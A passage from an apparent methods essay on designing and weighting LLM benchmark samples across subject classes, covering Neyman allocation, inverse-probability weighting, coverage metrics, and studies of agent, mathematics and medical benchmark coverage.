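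Sparse classes may also have a maximum, because their sources may support only a limited number of questions. If the thin group had only 60 sound questions, it could not supply the 90 that Neyman allocation requires. The usual solution, also given in *Probability Sampling Designs* (2016), is to take all 60 and apply the rule again to the remaining groups, which would get 568 and 372. Wesołowski and colleagues prove that repeating this step as needed gives the best allocation within the limits. Using every available question still leaves some uncertainty about the class, because a new source would make other questions possible.

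### Correcting the overall score

Over-sampling a class distorts the overall score unless the evaluator corrects for it. With 333 questions per group in the example, the unweighted average would be 75% instead of 89%.

The correction is *inverse-probability weighting*, which counts each answer in proportion to one divided by its question's chance of selection. If a pool has N questions and question i has a probability π_i of selection, the estimate is

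p̂ = (1/N) Σ y_i / π_i

where y_i is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the sum covers the selected questions. In the example, an answer about a well-documented subject would count 14 times as much as one about a thinly documented subject, which brings the expected score back to 89%.

*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this estimate is unbiased for any division into strata and any allocation with at least one randomly drawn question per stratum. This means that estimates from many repeated draws would average out to the true score, although a single estimate can be far off.

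*AMLworld-Compact* (2026) applies the same idea to tests of money-laundering detection. It keeps every illicit transaction and samples two, four or eight times as many ordinary ones. The small test set therefore contains many rare cases, and weighting can still recover results for the original mix.

Weighting cannot correct for a class with no questions, because there are no answers to weight. It also depends on random selection within each class. If writers choose the easiest facts about mosses, weighting will carry that bias into the overall score. A library scheme does not list the possible questions in each class, so the evaluator does not know how many there are and has to choose each class's weight on other grounds.

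### Tests of variance-based allocation

Several studies from 2026 test whether Neyman allocation works when evaluators do not know σ_h in advance. Liu and colleagues estimated σ_h from a smaller *surrogate* model. The surrogate answered each question ten times, and the researchers sorted the questions into five strata by how much those answers differed in meaning. They then used the surrogate's consistency to decide how many questions from each stratum to give the target model.

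The main comparison of allocation rules used MMLU-Redux, a corrected set of 3,000 questions from 57 academic subjects. The researchers simulated samples of 50 to 800 questions. These are the average squared errors in the estimated score, as percentages of the error from simple random sampling:

| Allocation | Squared error |
|---|---|
| Proportional | 91.4% |
| Equal | 90.9% |
| Power, q = 0.5 | 86.3% |
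| Neyman, with estimates from the surrogate | 83.7% |
| Neyman, with the true values | 82.8% |

The gains look smaller when measured by standard error. A squared error of 91% corresponds to a standard error of about 95%, and 84% corresponds to about 91%. Across four benchmarks, the method with surrogate estimates needed an average of 23% fewer labelled answers than simple random sampling.

The difference between the power rule and the surrogate method may be due to chance. Each squared error came from 3,000 simulated draws, so it is uncertain by about 2.6% of its value. With samples of 100 questions, the surrogate method even beat Neyman allocation with the true values (80.7% against 85.7%). The power rule uses only stratum sizes, so it may be nearly as good for much less work.

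These strata, based on model uncertainty rather than subject, separated questions the surrogate answered consistently from those it answered inconsistently. A subject class usually contains both, so subject strata would probably have given smaller gains.

Evaluators without a surrogate can estimate σ_h from a *pilot*, a small first round of questions in every class. If the pilot is too small, the estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose a model answers 98% of the questions in a class correctly. In a pilot of two questions, it has a 96% chance of getting both right. The estimated variance will then be zero, and the Neyman rule will give the class no more questions, even if the class accounts for half the overall score.

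In *TS-Neyman*, Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026) simulated a population with five strata and error rates from 2% to 35%. Compared with Neyman allocation using the true values, Neyman allocation based on a small pilot had between 4 and 38 times the squared error, and equal allocation had at most 1.5 times.

Their own method keeps a range of plausible variances for each stratum instead of committing to one estimate. Before every new question, it draws a variance at random from each range and uses these draws to pick the stratum where another question would most reduce the overall variance. A stratum with few questions has a wide range of plausible variances, so it still has a chance of being picked. The squared error stayed within about 15% of the ideal.

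In a further test, raising the pilot from two observations per stratum to five almost eliminated the problem, even for the simple method. But that test used continuous scores, and five is too few for right-or-wrong answers, because a model with 95% accuracy would get all five right 77% of the time. Bringing that chance below 5% would take a pilot of about 60 questions per stratum.

Cai and Rafi (2022), in *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots*, found that Neyman allocation can also do worse than an equal split in experiments that compare two groups. With a pilot of 20 people and normally distributed outcomes, it did worse unless one group's standard deviation was at least 1.43 times the other's. With a pilot of 50, the threshold was 1.23. For accuracies between 20% and 80%, the standard deviation of a single answer varies only from 0.4 to 0.5, a ratio of at most 1.25.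 Variance-based allocation is therefore unlikely to help much unless the model is almost always right or almost always wrong in some classes.

Sharing information between strata makes small pilots more useful. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied how many times to repeat each question when a model's answers vary between attempts. Estimating each question's variance separately reduced the overall variance by 6–9% compared with repeating every question equally, even with settings chosen in hindsight. Using the results on all the questions to improve each estimate reduced it by 13–34%. The second approach could also help an evaluator with many small classes, although Shen and colleagues did not test it for choosing new questions.

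*ReLE* (Robust Efficient Live Evaluation; Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese evaluation system covering 304 models and 207,843 questions, samples questions in two stages. It first tests each model on 5% of the questions in each of 22 strata. It then divides the remaining budget by the Neyman rule with costs and stops testing a stratum once its estimate is precise enough. This reduced the estimated cost from $69,000 to $20,700. For a subset of 50 models, the resulting ranking correlated at 0.96 with the ranking from the full question set.

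The strata average about 9,400 questions, so the 5% pilots average about 470, enough to avoid most false zeros. In a class with 50 questions, a pilot would contain only two or three. A high correlation between overall rankings also does not show that the method preserved the results for small subjects.

Morikawa and colleagues warn that optimising for one average can leave too few questions for groups that matter for fairness or safety, and they recommend a minimum number of questions per stratum. For an evaluation of sparse classes, equal or power allocation with a minimum seems a better starting point. Variance estimates could then help divide the remaining budget.

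### What the weights can stand for

A class's weight in the overall score could be based on the volume of its literature, how often people ask about it, its economic value, the harm wrong answers could do, or the principle that every subject counts equally.

**Volume of literature** is easy to measure because libraries and indexes already count publications. It suits an evaluator who wants to know how much of recorded knowledge a model has learned. But it gives most of the score to well-documented subjects and little to poorly documented ones, even when many people need answers about them.

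Dividing the questions by **use**, meaning how often users ask about each subject, is the natural way to predict how often they will get a right answer. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) gives a theoretical argument for this. It represents an AI model's knowledge as points on a line of tasks, where longer gaps between points contain more tasks and larger errors. Suppose two gaps have lengths of 1 and 3. A benchmark with one question per gap measures an average gap length of 2, but three quarters of randomly chosen tasks fall in the longer gap, so users experience an average of 2.5. Giving every subject equal weight can therefore understate users' difficulties if they ask many questions about subjects where the model's knowledge is sparse.

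That argument assumes that users' tasks are spread evenly along the line. Real usage may favour well-documented subjects, and the companies that hold usage records rarely publish them in enough detail to check. People may also stop asking about subjects on which the model has failed them, so weighting by usage could make those weaknesses look unimportant.

Dividing questions by **economic value** is useful for deciding where AI could do paid work. *GDPval* (2025) selected nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US GDP. From each sector, it chose up to five mainly digital occupations with the highest total wages, 44 in all. Other occupations have no tasks, so later weighting cannot include them.

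*Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) used 220 of these tasks, five per occupation, and weighted each occupation by its sector's share of GDP and its own share of employment in that sector. The paper left wages out of the weights because it had already used them to value each task, and counting them twice would have given highly paid occupations too much influence. A subject evaluation could have the same problem if it counted expensive errors more heavily and also weighted subjects by their economic value. Economic weights also give little importance to knowledge that people rarely pay for, such as the history of a small religious community.

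**Potential harm** is a sensible basis when a few subjects, such as drug doses, account for most of the danger. An evaluator could multiply each subject's share of use by the estimated harm from a wrong answer. If errors in the example's thin group did ten times as much harm as errors elsewhere, the overall score would fall from 89% to about 77%. Such harm is hard to estimate, and evaluators may disagree by much more than a factor of ten. Wrong answers on the same subject can also do very different amounts of harm.

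Giving each subject the same number of questions keeps the largest subjects from dominating the score and requires no estimates of use or harm. It is a reasonable choice for measuring breadth of knowledge, but it depends heavily on how the scheme divides subjects, as with Dewey's religion class.

The weight given to each class can greatly affect rankings. Fang and colleagues ranked their models with three sets of weights, one favouring general language ability, one professional subjects and one reasoning. A model's best and worst ranks differed by an average of 11.4 places, compared with about five on two older Chinese benchmarks. Using the full question set for 50 models reduced the average difference only to 10.8, so sampling error was not the main cause.

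By contrast, *GENEB* (2026), which tests 40 models of genetic sequences on 100 tasks, found that the models' ranking barely changed when each of 13 categories had equal weight instead of each task. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.988. Weights matter less when the same models do well in every category.

Evaluators can report several weightings of the same answers if every class has enough questions. In the three-group example, the equally weighted score has a standard error of 2.5 points under proportional allocation and 1.2 under equal allocation. Evaluators who expect readers to want different weights should avoid an allocation that suits only one set of weights. They should also publish the main weights before testing, so that nobody can choose weights afterwards to favour a particular model.

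### Drawing classes, then entities

Giving each class the same number of questions doesn't ensure that rare facts are covered, because question writers may choose the best-known facts in every class. A two-stage design can control both the subject and the rarity of the material.

Hidiroglou describes how Statistics Canada groups businesses for its surveys by region and industry, using a standard industrial classification, and then by size. The surveys often include all of the largest businesses and a sample of the rest. An evaluator could similarly group material by subject and then by how often documents mention it.

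Suppose a scheme has 1,000 usable classes, and publication counts suggest that 700 are well documented and 300 are sparsely documented. The evaluator draws 50 classes at random from each group. For each selected class, the evaluator lists entities from indexes, reference works and databases, and counts the documents that mention each one. The evaluator then uses the same count threshold in every class to separate common entities from rare ones, because ranks within each class would not be comparable across classes.

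The evaluator then draws ten common and ten rare entities from each class and writes one question about each, for 2,000 questions in total. Random selection from the list keeps writers from favouring entities they already know. If a sparse class has fewer than ten common entities, the evaluator can use all of them.

An entity's chance of selection is the chance of selecting its class multiplied by the chance of selecting the entity within that class. A sparse class has a 50/300, or 1/6, chance of selection. If it has 360 rare entities, each has a 10/360, or 1/36, chance within the class. Each entity's overall chance is therefore 1/216, so the answer about it represents 216 entities in an estimate for everything on the lists. An evaluator who wants to weight the answers by use or harm can replace the entity counts with those weights.

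Twenty questions per class is a reasonable number if preparing a class is expensive. For a fixed budget, the number of questions per class that gives the most precise overall estimate is about

k = √(C / c) × σ_w / σ_b

where C is the cost of finding sources and specialists for a new class, c is the cost of one question, σ_w is the standard deviation of answers within a class and σ_b is the standard deviation of accuracy between classes. If a new class costs as much as 20 questions, accuracy averages 70% and σ_b is 10 points, k is about 20.

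The design produces four groups of 500 questions, covering common and rare entities in both well-documented and sparse classes. At 50% accuracy, each group's score would have a standard error of about 2.6 points, allowing for variation between classes. The evaluation would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 10 points between sparse and well-documented classes at the same level of rarity. It would have the same chance of detecting a difference of about 9 points between common and rare entities within the same classes, if the gap were similar in every class.

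These comparisons would also test the third premise. Writing 400 questions in each of 20 classes, as proposed earlier, would measure those classes more precisely, but drawing 100 classes gives better evidence about the rest of the scheme.

A two-stage sample can show that models often fail in sparse classes, but it won't identify every class where they fail, because most classes would have no questions. Even in a class with 20 questions, the score has a standard error of about 11 points at 50% accuracy. Measuring all 1,000 classes to within 10 points could take 96,000 questions. The fifth premise is therefore plausible for broad groups of classes, but not for every class in a large scheme.

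## Measuring how much of a scheme a question set covers

The first premise is that current question sets over-weight some subjects. To test it, an evaluator has to count the questions in each class and compare each class's share with the share it ought to have. The *coverage* of a question set is how much of a scheme it reaches, regardless of a model's score. *MSC-180* covers 60 of the 63 top-level branches of mathematics, even though the best prover solved problems in only 25 of them. Some researchers also write about covering the concepts inside a model, which is a different measurement.

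### Four kinds of measure

The simplest measure is the share of classes with at least one question. A stricter version counts only classes with a minimum number of questions. A minimum of 30, for example, keeps the standard error of each class's score below about 9 points.

The *representation ratio* compares a class's share of the questions, q_h, with its share of a reference, r_h:

R_h = q_h / r_h

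The ratio compares a class's share of the question set with its share of a reference, which could be all the publications in a field or all the questions that users ask. A ratio of 2 means that the class's share of the question set is twice its share of the reference.

The remaining measures reduce the whole distribution to one number. Normalised entropy is

−Σ q_h ln q_h / ln H

where H is the number of classes. It equals 1 when every class has the same number of questions and 0 when one class has them all. A *divergence* measures how far the questions are from a chosen reference. The easiest to interpret is the total variation distance,

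TVD = ½ Σ |q_h − r_h|

which is the share of the questions that would have to move to other classes to match the reference exactly.

Another common choice is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both distributions with their average, m_h = (q_h + r_h)/2:

JSD = ½ Σ q_h log₂(q_h/m_h) + ½ Σ r_h log₂(r_h/m_h)

*LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) explains that the measure treats the two distributions alike and always lies between 0 and 1. So it stays finite even when a class has no questions.

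Total variation distance and Jensen–Shannon divergence can rank the same cases differently. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) used both to compare the kinds of research that models and people propose. For methods in machine learning, GPT-OSS-120B was slightly closer to people than GPT-OSS-20B by total variation distance (0.523 against 0.532) but slightly further away by Jensen–Shannon divergence (0.266 against 0.254).

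The number of classes a question set covers can depend heavily on how many questions a class needs to count as covered. Suppose a field has 100 classes. Ten large ones hold 9% of the material each, and the other 90 share the remaining 10% equally. An evaluator who draws 1,000 questions at random from the material will get about 90 from each large class and about 1.1 from each small one. The chance that a given small class gets none is about 33%, so about 60 of the 90 get at least one. The sample therefore covers about 70 of the 100 classes if one question is enough, but only the ten large ones if a class needs at least 30.

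| Measure | 1,000 random questions | 10,000 random questions | 10 questions in every class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes reached | about 70% | 100% | 100% |
| Classes with at least 30 questions | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Normalised entropy | 0.61 | 0.62 | 1 |
| TVD from equal shares | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| TVD from shares of the material | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.80 |

The share of classes reached rises from 70% to 100% when the evaluator draws ten times as many questions from the same mix of subjects, so it is a poor way to compare question sets of different sizes. Requiring at least 30 questions per class exposes the problem with the random samples, but it also gives the evenly spread set a coverage of zero. No set of 1,000 questions could have 30 in more than 33 classes.

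Representation ratios are noisy in small classes. With the 1,000 random questions, about 30 of the small classes would have a ratio of 0 and about nine would have a ratio of 2.7 or more, even though the sampling favoured none of them. An evaluator who reports these ratios should also give the number of questions in each class.

### Agent benchmarks and types of work

The largest study of this kind concerns AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in several steps, for example by using a web browser. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compares 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks in total, to the occupations listed in O\*NET.

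They used two trees. The first divides work into 23 job families, such as legal work or management. Below these are 743 occupations that involve computers, and 5,806 task descriptions. The second tree divides work by activity, at three levels with 4, 9 and 41 categories. The 41 include "getting information" and "working with computers".

GPT-5 received each task's instructions and the full list of categories, and named every category that applied. To save money, the researchers gave it only 10,288 of the 72,342 tasks. They included all the tasks from small benchmarks and 300 from most of the large ones. GPT-5 assigned 91.2% of the tasks to a valid place in the first tree and 95.5% in the second.

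The paper gives two accounts of how people checked the labels. According to the main text, two annotators examined 90 tasks, and agreement was 90.9% for job families and 89.3% for activities. According to the appendix, three graduate students examined 20 tasks from each benchmark, and the figures were 92% and 93%. The students judged whether GPT-5's labels were appropriate, which usually produces higher agreement than having people choose their own labels.

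Even rare labelling errors can inflate the share of classes reached. If GPT-5 wrongly assigned a particular job family to one task in 1,000, about ten of the 10,288 tasks would carry that label and the family would count as covered. Requiring a minimum number of tasks per class would reduce this problem.

Together, the benchmarks covered 56.5% of the first tree and 85.4% of the second. These are some of the individual results:

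| Benchmark | What it tests | Tasks | Job families covered | Activities covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Professional work | 220 | 47.8% | 58.5% |
| GAIA | Questions for a general assistant | 466 | 47.8% | 26.8% |
| TheAgentCompany | Work in a simulated company | 175 | 30.4% | 56.1% |
| SWE-bench | Fixing software | 2,294 | 13.0% | 17.1% |
| WebShop | Online shopping | 12,251 | 8.7% | 12.2% |

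GDPval has the widest coverage overall, though GAIA matches it on job families. WebShop has more than 50 times as many tasks as GDPval but covers far fewer types of work.

The percentages depend heavily on the level of the tree. Wang and colleagues define coverage as the share of complete paths, from the top of the tree to its most specific level. But every percentage for job families is a whole number of 23rds, and nearly all those for activities are whole numbers of 41sts. The total of 56.5% is 13 of the 23 job families, and GDPval's 47.8% is 11. (Three of the 43 benchmarks have activity figures that fit ninths instead, so the researchers probably used the coarser level for those.)

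Coverage would be much lower at a finer level. GDPval's 220 tasks come from 44 occupations. If each task counted only towards its own occupation, GDPval would cover about 6% of the 743 occupations. If each task also matched only one task description, GDPval would cover at most 4% of the 5,806 descriptions.

*Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) reports coverage of O\*NET's intermediate activities, which are more specific than the 41 categories. Its benchmark has 114 questions relevant to economists, but they cover only two of that occupation's ten intermediate activities. For purchasing coordinators, 117 questions cover one of ten.

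The number of tasks in each family is better evidence for the first premise than the percentage of families reached. Wang and colleagues found that programming dominated the benchmarks, although the computer and mathematical family accounts for only 7.6% of US employment in their data. Management had 1.4% of the benchmark examples, architecture and engineering 0.7%, and law 0.3%. These percentages are out of 19,179 examples, a total that presumably counts a task twice if it falls in two families. Law would have about 58 examples across all 43 benchmarks, enough for it to count as covered.

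The researchers estimate that 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital, so physical work does not explain why these fields are missing. They suggest that developers prefer tasks with clear instructions and answers that are easy to check.

These shares describe the sample of 10,288 tasks. Three benchmarks (ColBench, WorkArena and WebShop) make up 68% of the full collection, but the researchers reduced them to 14% of the sample, which keeps them from dominating the shares. The shares would be different if every task counted equally.

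*Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (Hudson, 2026) mapped 452 public benchmarks to the same 41 activities and found that they covered only 24 (58.5%). The 17 they missed include operating vehicles, coaching people and resolving conflicts.

The gap between 24 and 35 activities may have several causes. Hudson assigned each benchmark to the activities it mainly tests, while GPT-5 could name every activity involved in each task. Wang and colleagues also included two benchmarks of social interaction and two of physical work. Coverage figures are comparable only if the researchers used the same labelling rules and the same list of classes.

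In Hudson's results, benchmarks are spread unevenly across the activities they cover. The 452 benchmarks have 1,750 assignments to activities, since one benchmark can count towards several. "Processing information" and "making decisions and solving problems" have over 300 assignments each, together more than a third of the total.

### Branches of mathematics

Mathematics is a good field for calculating representation ratios, because reviewing services have assigned subject codes to most of its literature. *Topical Bias in Generalist Mathematics Journals* (Grcar, 2010) used the ratio to test whether journals that claim to cover all of mathematics do so. Its reference set was 854,547 items from 2000 to 2009 in the Zentralblatt database, now called zbMATH.

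In the *Proceedings of the American Mathematical Society*, 309 of 4,758 papers, or 6.49%, had a code for group theory. The share in the whole database was 2.63%. The ratio is therefore

6.49 / 2.63 = 2.47

Grcar reports ratios as base-2 logarithms, so double the expected share becomes +1 and half becomes −1. The journal had at least twice the expected share of papers in 25 subjects and at most half in 18. It strongly under-represented seven of the ten subjects with the most papers. Some of the most over-represented subjects were small. Commutative rings, for example, accounted for less than 1% of all papers but had a ratio of about 6.

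Collections of problems for AI systems have similar imbalances. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) contains 7,559 mathematical statements written in Lean, each with one or more codes from the mathematics scheme. Number theory codes appear on 62% of the statements and combinatorics codes on 31%, and some statements have both.

Probability theory and ordinary differential equations each accounted for more than 4% of the papers in Grcar's reference. Neither is among the ten most common subjects in *Formal Conjectures*, so each has at most 108 statements, or 1.4%. Their representation ratios are therefore below 0.36.

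The mix of subjects reflects the sources. Problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, who worked largely on number theory and combinatorics, supplied 45% of the statements, and an encyclopedia of integer sequences supplied another 24%.

The way the collection counts problems could exaggerate the imbalance, because one problem often produces several statements, and 2,994 of the statements are textbook results, tests or other supporting material. But even if all 2,994 were about number theory, number theory would still account for at least 37% of the remaining statements.

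*OpenFrontiers* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2026) gathered 12,151 records of open research problems from 62 sources, three of which supplied 85% of the records. About two thirds of all records have mathematics codes, which cover 44 of the 63 top-level classes (70%). These records use only 218 distinct codes, so they cover at most 3.6% of the 6,022 most specific classes.

The second figure probably understates the variety of the problems. Yao and colleagues derived nearly all the codes from broader labels, such as the field a source had given a problem. Curators chose only 297 of the 8,203 code assignments. A problem on a narrow topic cannot count towards coverage at the finest level if it has only a broad code.

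Yao and colleagues also built a benchmark of 200 problems. Of the 110 that researchers or AI systems had solved in 2026, 19 (17%) are about group theory, more than six times the field's share of papers in Grcar's reference. Sixteen of the 110 came from the Kourovka Notebook, a long-running list of unsolved problems in group theory.

A representation ratio can also depend on how researchers count papers with several codes. *EternalMath* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) generated questions from about 400 recent papers and lists 7.0% of those papers under group theory. Dividing by Grcar's 2.63% gives a ratio of 2.7. But Grcar counted a paper once under each of its subjects, so the shares add up to 156.5%, while those in *EternalMath* add up to about 100%. Rescaling Grcar's shares to total 100% reduces the group theory figure to 1.7% and raises the ratio to 4.2.

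Group theory is over-represented either way, but the comparison is rough. Grcar's reference is more than 15 years older than the papers in *EternalMath*. The 7.0% is also a share of papers, not of questions, and Ma and colleagues later removed questions that all their test models could answer, which may have changed the mix of subjects.

Labelling errors can make a collection look more varied than it is. *BIG-MATH* (Albalak, Phung and colleagues, 2025) assembled about 250,000 problems for training models and used GPT-4o-mini to assign each to one of the 63 top-level classes. The largest class was operations research, the study of how to make the best decisions in complex systems.

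Albalak and colleagues found that the problems in that class were mostly ordinary algebra, geometry and statistics in practical settings. One is to find the cost price of a book, given the profit from selling it at two different prices. A scheme for research papers has no obvious place for such a question, so the model assigned the closest match. A coverage report based on these labels would show tens of thousands of problems in a field that the collection hardly tests.

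The results for mathematics support the first premise, but the over-weighted subjects are not always the best documented. Group theory is over-weighted despite being a fairly small field, and *Formal Conjectures* under-weights probability theory, which is a large one.

### A medical benchmark with few items per branch

*MEDMETA* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026) is a benchmark built from 81 medical meta-analyses in 24 specialties. A meta-analysis combines the results of earlier studies. The model has to write each meta-analysis's conclusion, either from the title alone or with summaries of the earlier studies.

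According to the appendix, the benchmark spans the major branches of MeSH. The appendix lists 70 of them, although the main text gives the number as 64. With 81 items, a perfectly even spread would still give most of the 70 branches only one item each, and 30 items per branch would require 2,100. The listed branches also come from only five of the 16 top-level branches of MeSH, which leaves out health care, for example. They include plant structures and animal diseases, which few meta-analyses about patients would cover.

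The researchers started with a much wider selection and lost most of it through filtering:

| Step | Papers left | Topics |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-analyses and systematic reviews from 2018 to 2025 with full text | 82,233 | not reported |
| Earlier studies available and a clear conclusion | 4,740 | 330 raw topics |
| Assigned by a model to a listed specialty | 1,463 | 64 specialties |
| Conclusion recoverable from the summaries | 187 | not reported |
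| Sampled by year of publication | 81 | 24 specialties |

The last step balanced the papers by year, and nothing balanced them by specialty. If each of the 81 papers had been equally likely to come from any of the 64 specialties, the set would have covered about 46 of them. It covered 24, which suggests that the filters removed far more papers from some specialties than from others, or that some specialties had far more papers from the start.

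The 24 specialties average 3.4 items each, too few for a useful score in most of them. *MEDMETA* may still be a good test of whether models can draw conclusions from several studies, but it cannot show how that ability varies across medicine. It also provides little evidence for the first premise, because Ha and colleagues do not compare the mix of specialties with any reference.

### Defending the reference

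How balanced a question set is depends on the distribution it is compared with. In the example with 100 classes, the set with ten questions in every class matches equal shares exactly, but 80% of its questions would have to move to other classes to match each class's share of the material.

Representation ratios for agent benchmarks also depend on the reference shares. If each of the 23 job families should have an equal share, or 4.3%, the ratio for law is 0.07. If the shares should follow employment, the ratio is higher, because far fewer than one worker in 23 has a legal job. If they should follow total earnings, the ratio is lower than it is for employment, because legal work pays well. Someone who wants to argue that benchmarks neglect law could choose the reference that gives the lowest ratio.

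*JobBench* (2026) argues against choosing work tasks mainly by economic value, because this treats AI as a replacement for workers. It instead bases the choice on which tasks people want to delegate. By that standard, a benchmark with few questions on a valuable part of a job might not have a gap if people enjoy doing that part themselves.

Measuring coverage can also be circular if the reference scheme and the questions share a source. *SuperGPQA* has at least 50 questions in every one of its subfields, but its makers also wrote the list of subfields, so any subject they overlooked would be missing from both. Similarly, questions drawn at random from Wikipedia would look well balanced when measured against Wikipedia. An outside scheme avoids this problem only if its gaps differ from those of the questions.

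References also go out of date. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) warns that some tasks in O\*NET may have changed or disappeared, and that new ones may be missing. A benchmark of current work could look unbalanced because the reference is old.

As with weights, evaluators should choose and explain the reference before calculating results. They should also publish the number of questions in every class, at a stated level of the scheme, so that readers can apply a different reference. The evidence of imbalance is strongest when a class has a low ratio against every reasonably defensible reference. This is probably true of management in agent benchmarks, since its share of the tasks is small relative to all three references above. Whether medical question sets neglect particular specialties is still an open question.

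## Ways of dividing questions without a subject scheme

Evaluators can use a program to group questions instead of taking groups from a published list. The program can base the groups on the concepts that questions activate inside a model, the skills that questions require or the requests that users make. These groups may reveal weaknesses that cut across subjects, but they depend on the model, questions or users they came from.

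### Concepts inside a model

*Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2026) divides questions by concepts that a model learned in training. The method is called Competency Gaps.

A language model represents each token internally as a long list of numbers, called activations. Each number is usually involved in many unrelated topics, so people cannot interpret the list directly. A *sparse autoencoder* is a smaller network that learns to rebuild these lists from a large dictionary of patterns. A penalty for using many patterns at once encourages each pattern to correspond to one recognisable concept. Another model labels each concept based on texts that strongly activate it. The dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B, the main model in the study, has about 65,500 concepts.

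The method first measures how strongly each question activates each concept. If a(c, j) is the activation of concept c on token j, and question i has Lᵢ tokens, the activation score is

s(c, i) = Σⱼ a(c, j) / Lᵢ

Dividing by the number of tokens keeps long questions from counting more than short ones. The *coverage score* compares a concept's total with the average concept's total in the same benchmark:

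coverage(c) = Σᵢ s(c, i) / (average of this sum over all concepts)

The *performance score* is an average of the model's marks, mᵢ, in which questions that activate the concept more strongly count for more:

performance(c) = Σᵢ mᵢ s(c, i) / Σᵢ s(c, i)

Suppose a concept has an activation score of 0.6 on a question that the model answers correctly, 0.2 on one that it gets wrong and zero on all the others. The concept's performance score is 0.6/0.8, or 75%. If the average concept's activation scores add up to 0.4, this concept's coverage score is 0.8/0.4, or 2.

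Bohacek and colleagues applied the method to ten benchmarks of factual accuracy, mathematics, reasoning, and ethics and bias. A few concepts had very high coverage and most had little. The researchers counted 314 concepts, less than 1% of the dictionary, as missing from the whole set because their average coverage was below a small threshold. Nine of the ten benchmarks each missed at least 30% of the concepts.

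The skew is weak evidence that the benchmarks are unbalanced, because the coverage score uses equal shares as its reference, and ordinary text also activates some concepts far more than others. One of the ten best-covered concepts marks the start of a new conversation or topic. Comparing the benchmarks with a large sample of users' questions would be more informative.

Some of the missing concepts are unlikely to appear in any exam. One is "The assistant explaining why it needs more information". Such an explanation would normally occur in the model's answers, but for these ten benchmarks the researchers measured activations only on the questions. Other missing concepts, such as regulatory compliance, are more plausible gaps in the benchmarks.

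The method can find gaps within a subject. In MMLU, very few questions activated both a concept for Cuba and one for invasions or military conflict. This led the researchers to search for questions about the Cuban Missile Crisis. They found none, and none about the Arab Spring either. A count of questions by subject would not have revealed these gaps, because MMLU has plenty of history questions.

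A more serious problem for finding rare failures is that the method can detect gaps only for concepts in the autoencoder's dictionary. Suppose a model has learned so little about mosses that the dictionary has only a general concept for plants. The method would then find no gap in a benchmark without any questions on mosses. It could therefore miss the subjects the model knows least about, whereas a published scheme with a class for mosses would show that the benchmark had no questions in that class.

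A low score on a concept also needs checking, because Bohacek and colleagues warn that the concept may appear in the hardest questions. If a concept appears in only one question, a model that gets that question wrong scores zero on the concept, so the number of questions per concept matters as much as the number per subject class.

Qwen3-4B had scored poorly on a concept for foreign languages and names, so the researchers ran a follow-up test, giving it a logic problem ten times with unnamed characters and ten times with characters called Omar and Mahmoud. The model was right eight times without the names and three times with them. The researchers call this direct evidence of a weakness with foreign names, but a difference that large in either direction would arise by chance about 7% of the time. They also didn't test familiar names, so the model may have had trouble with names in general.

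### Trees of skills

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EvalTree*, group questions by the skill needed to answer them. Their program builds a tree in four steps:

1. A language model describes the skill that each question requires, without mentioning the question's specific content.
2. An embedding model turns each description into a point in space.
3. A clustering method splits the points into groups, splits each group again and continues down to single questions.
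4. A language model writes a summary of the skills in each group, working from the bottom of the tree to the top.

On MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems, GPT-4o mini scored 75.1% on counting combinations and arrangements, but 49.1% on using trigonometry to analyse geometric relationships. A single mathematics score would not show this difference.

To find weaknesses, the program tests whether accuracy in each group is significantly below a chosen threshold. It reports a group only if accuracy is also significantly below the threshold in all its sufficiently large subgroups. This is meant to prevent it from reporting algebra as a weakness when the model is weak only in abstract algebra.

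Zeng and colleagues did not correct for the number of tests, so chance alone could make some groups look weak. They partly addressed this by checking the weaknesses on held-out questions. Accuracy on those was generally below the threshold too, which is good evidence that many of the weaknesses were real.

A low score can still have a cause outside the model. In Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses, GPT-4 ranked below much weaker models in a group of requests labelled as inclusive and ethical communication. Many of these requests were toxic, and voters tended to prefer models that complied.

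The tree cannot reveal subjects that the benchmark leaves out, because the program builds it only from the benchmark's questions. But clusters can show that a benchmark contains less information than its size suggests. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) found clusters of similar questions in every benchmark it examined, and these clusters make the usual confidence intervals too narrow.

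### Groups from documents and user traffic

Clustering a separate collection of documents can reveal groups that have no test questions. Klearman, Revutchi and colleagues (2026) did this for tests of search systems in *Coverage, Not Averages*. Their program extracted the people, things and ideas mentioned in each document, linked similar ones and divided the resulting network into clusters. They then counted the test queries whose relevant documents fell in each cluster.

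In NFCorpus, a medical collection, 26 of the 326 clusters contained 17.3% of the documents but received 1.1% of the queries. The cluster on immune cells had 122 documents and one query, but would have had about 11 queries if they were distributed in proportion to documents.

Klearman and colleagues also report that existing benchmarks leave 40–50% of these clusters untested. This is less serious than it sounds, because NFCorpus has only 323 queries. If each query counted towards one cluster, spreading them at random over equal clusters would still leave about 37% of the clusters empty. The method cannot detect subjects that are missing from the document collection itself.

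Usage records offer another way to group tasks. In *Trace2Eval*, Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026) sampled 20,000 records of people using coding agents in June and July 2026, and identified 14,603 as being about code. They labelled these with 171 categories covering the type of task, the situation, the technical field and the user's role, then chose 129 tasks with a similar mix of categories. SWE-bench concentrates much more heavily on debugging.

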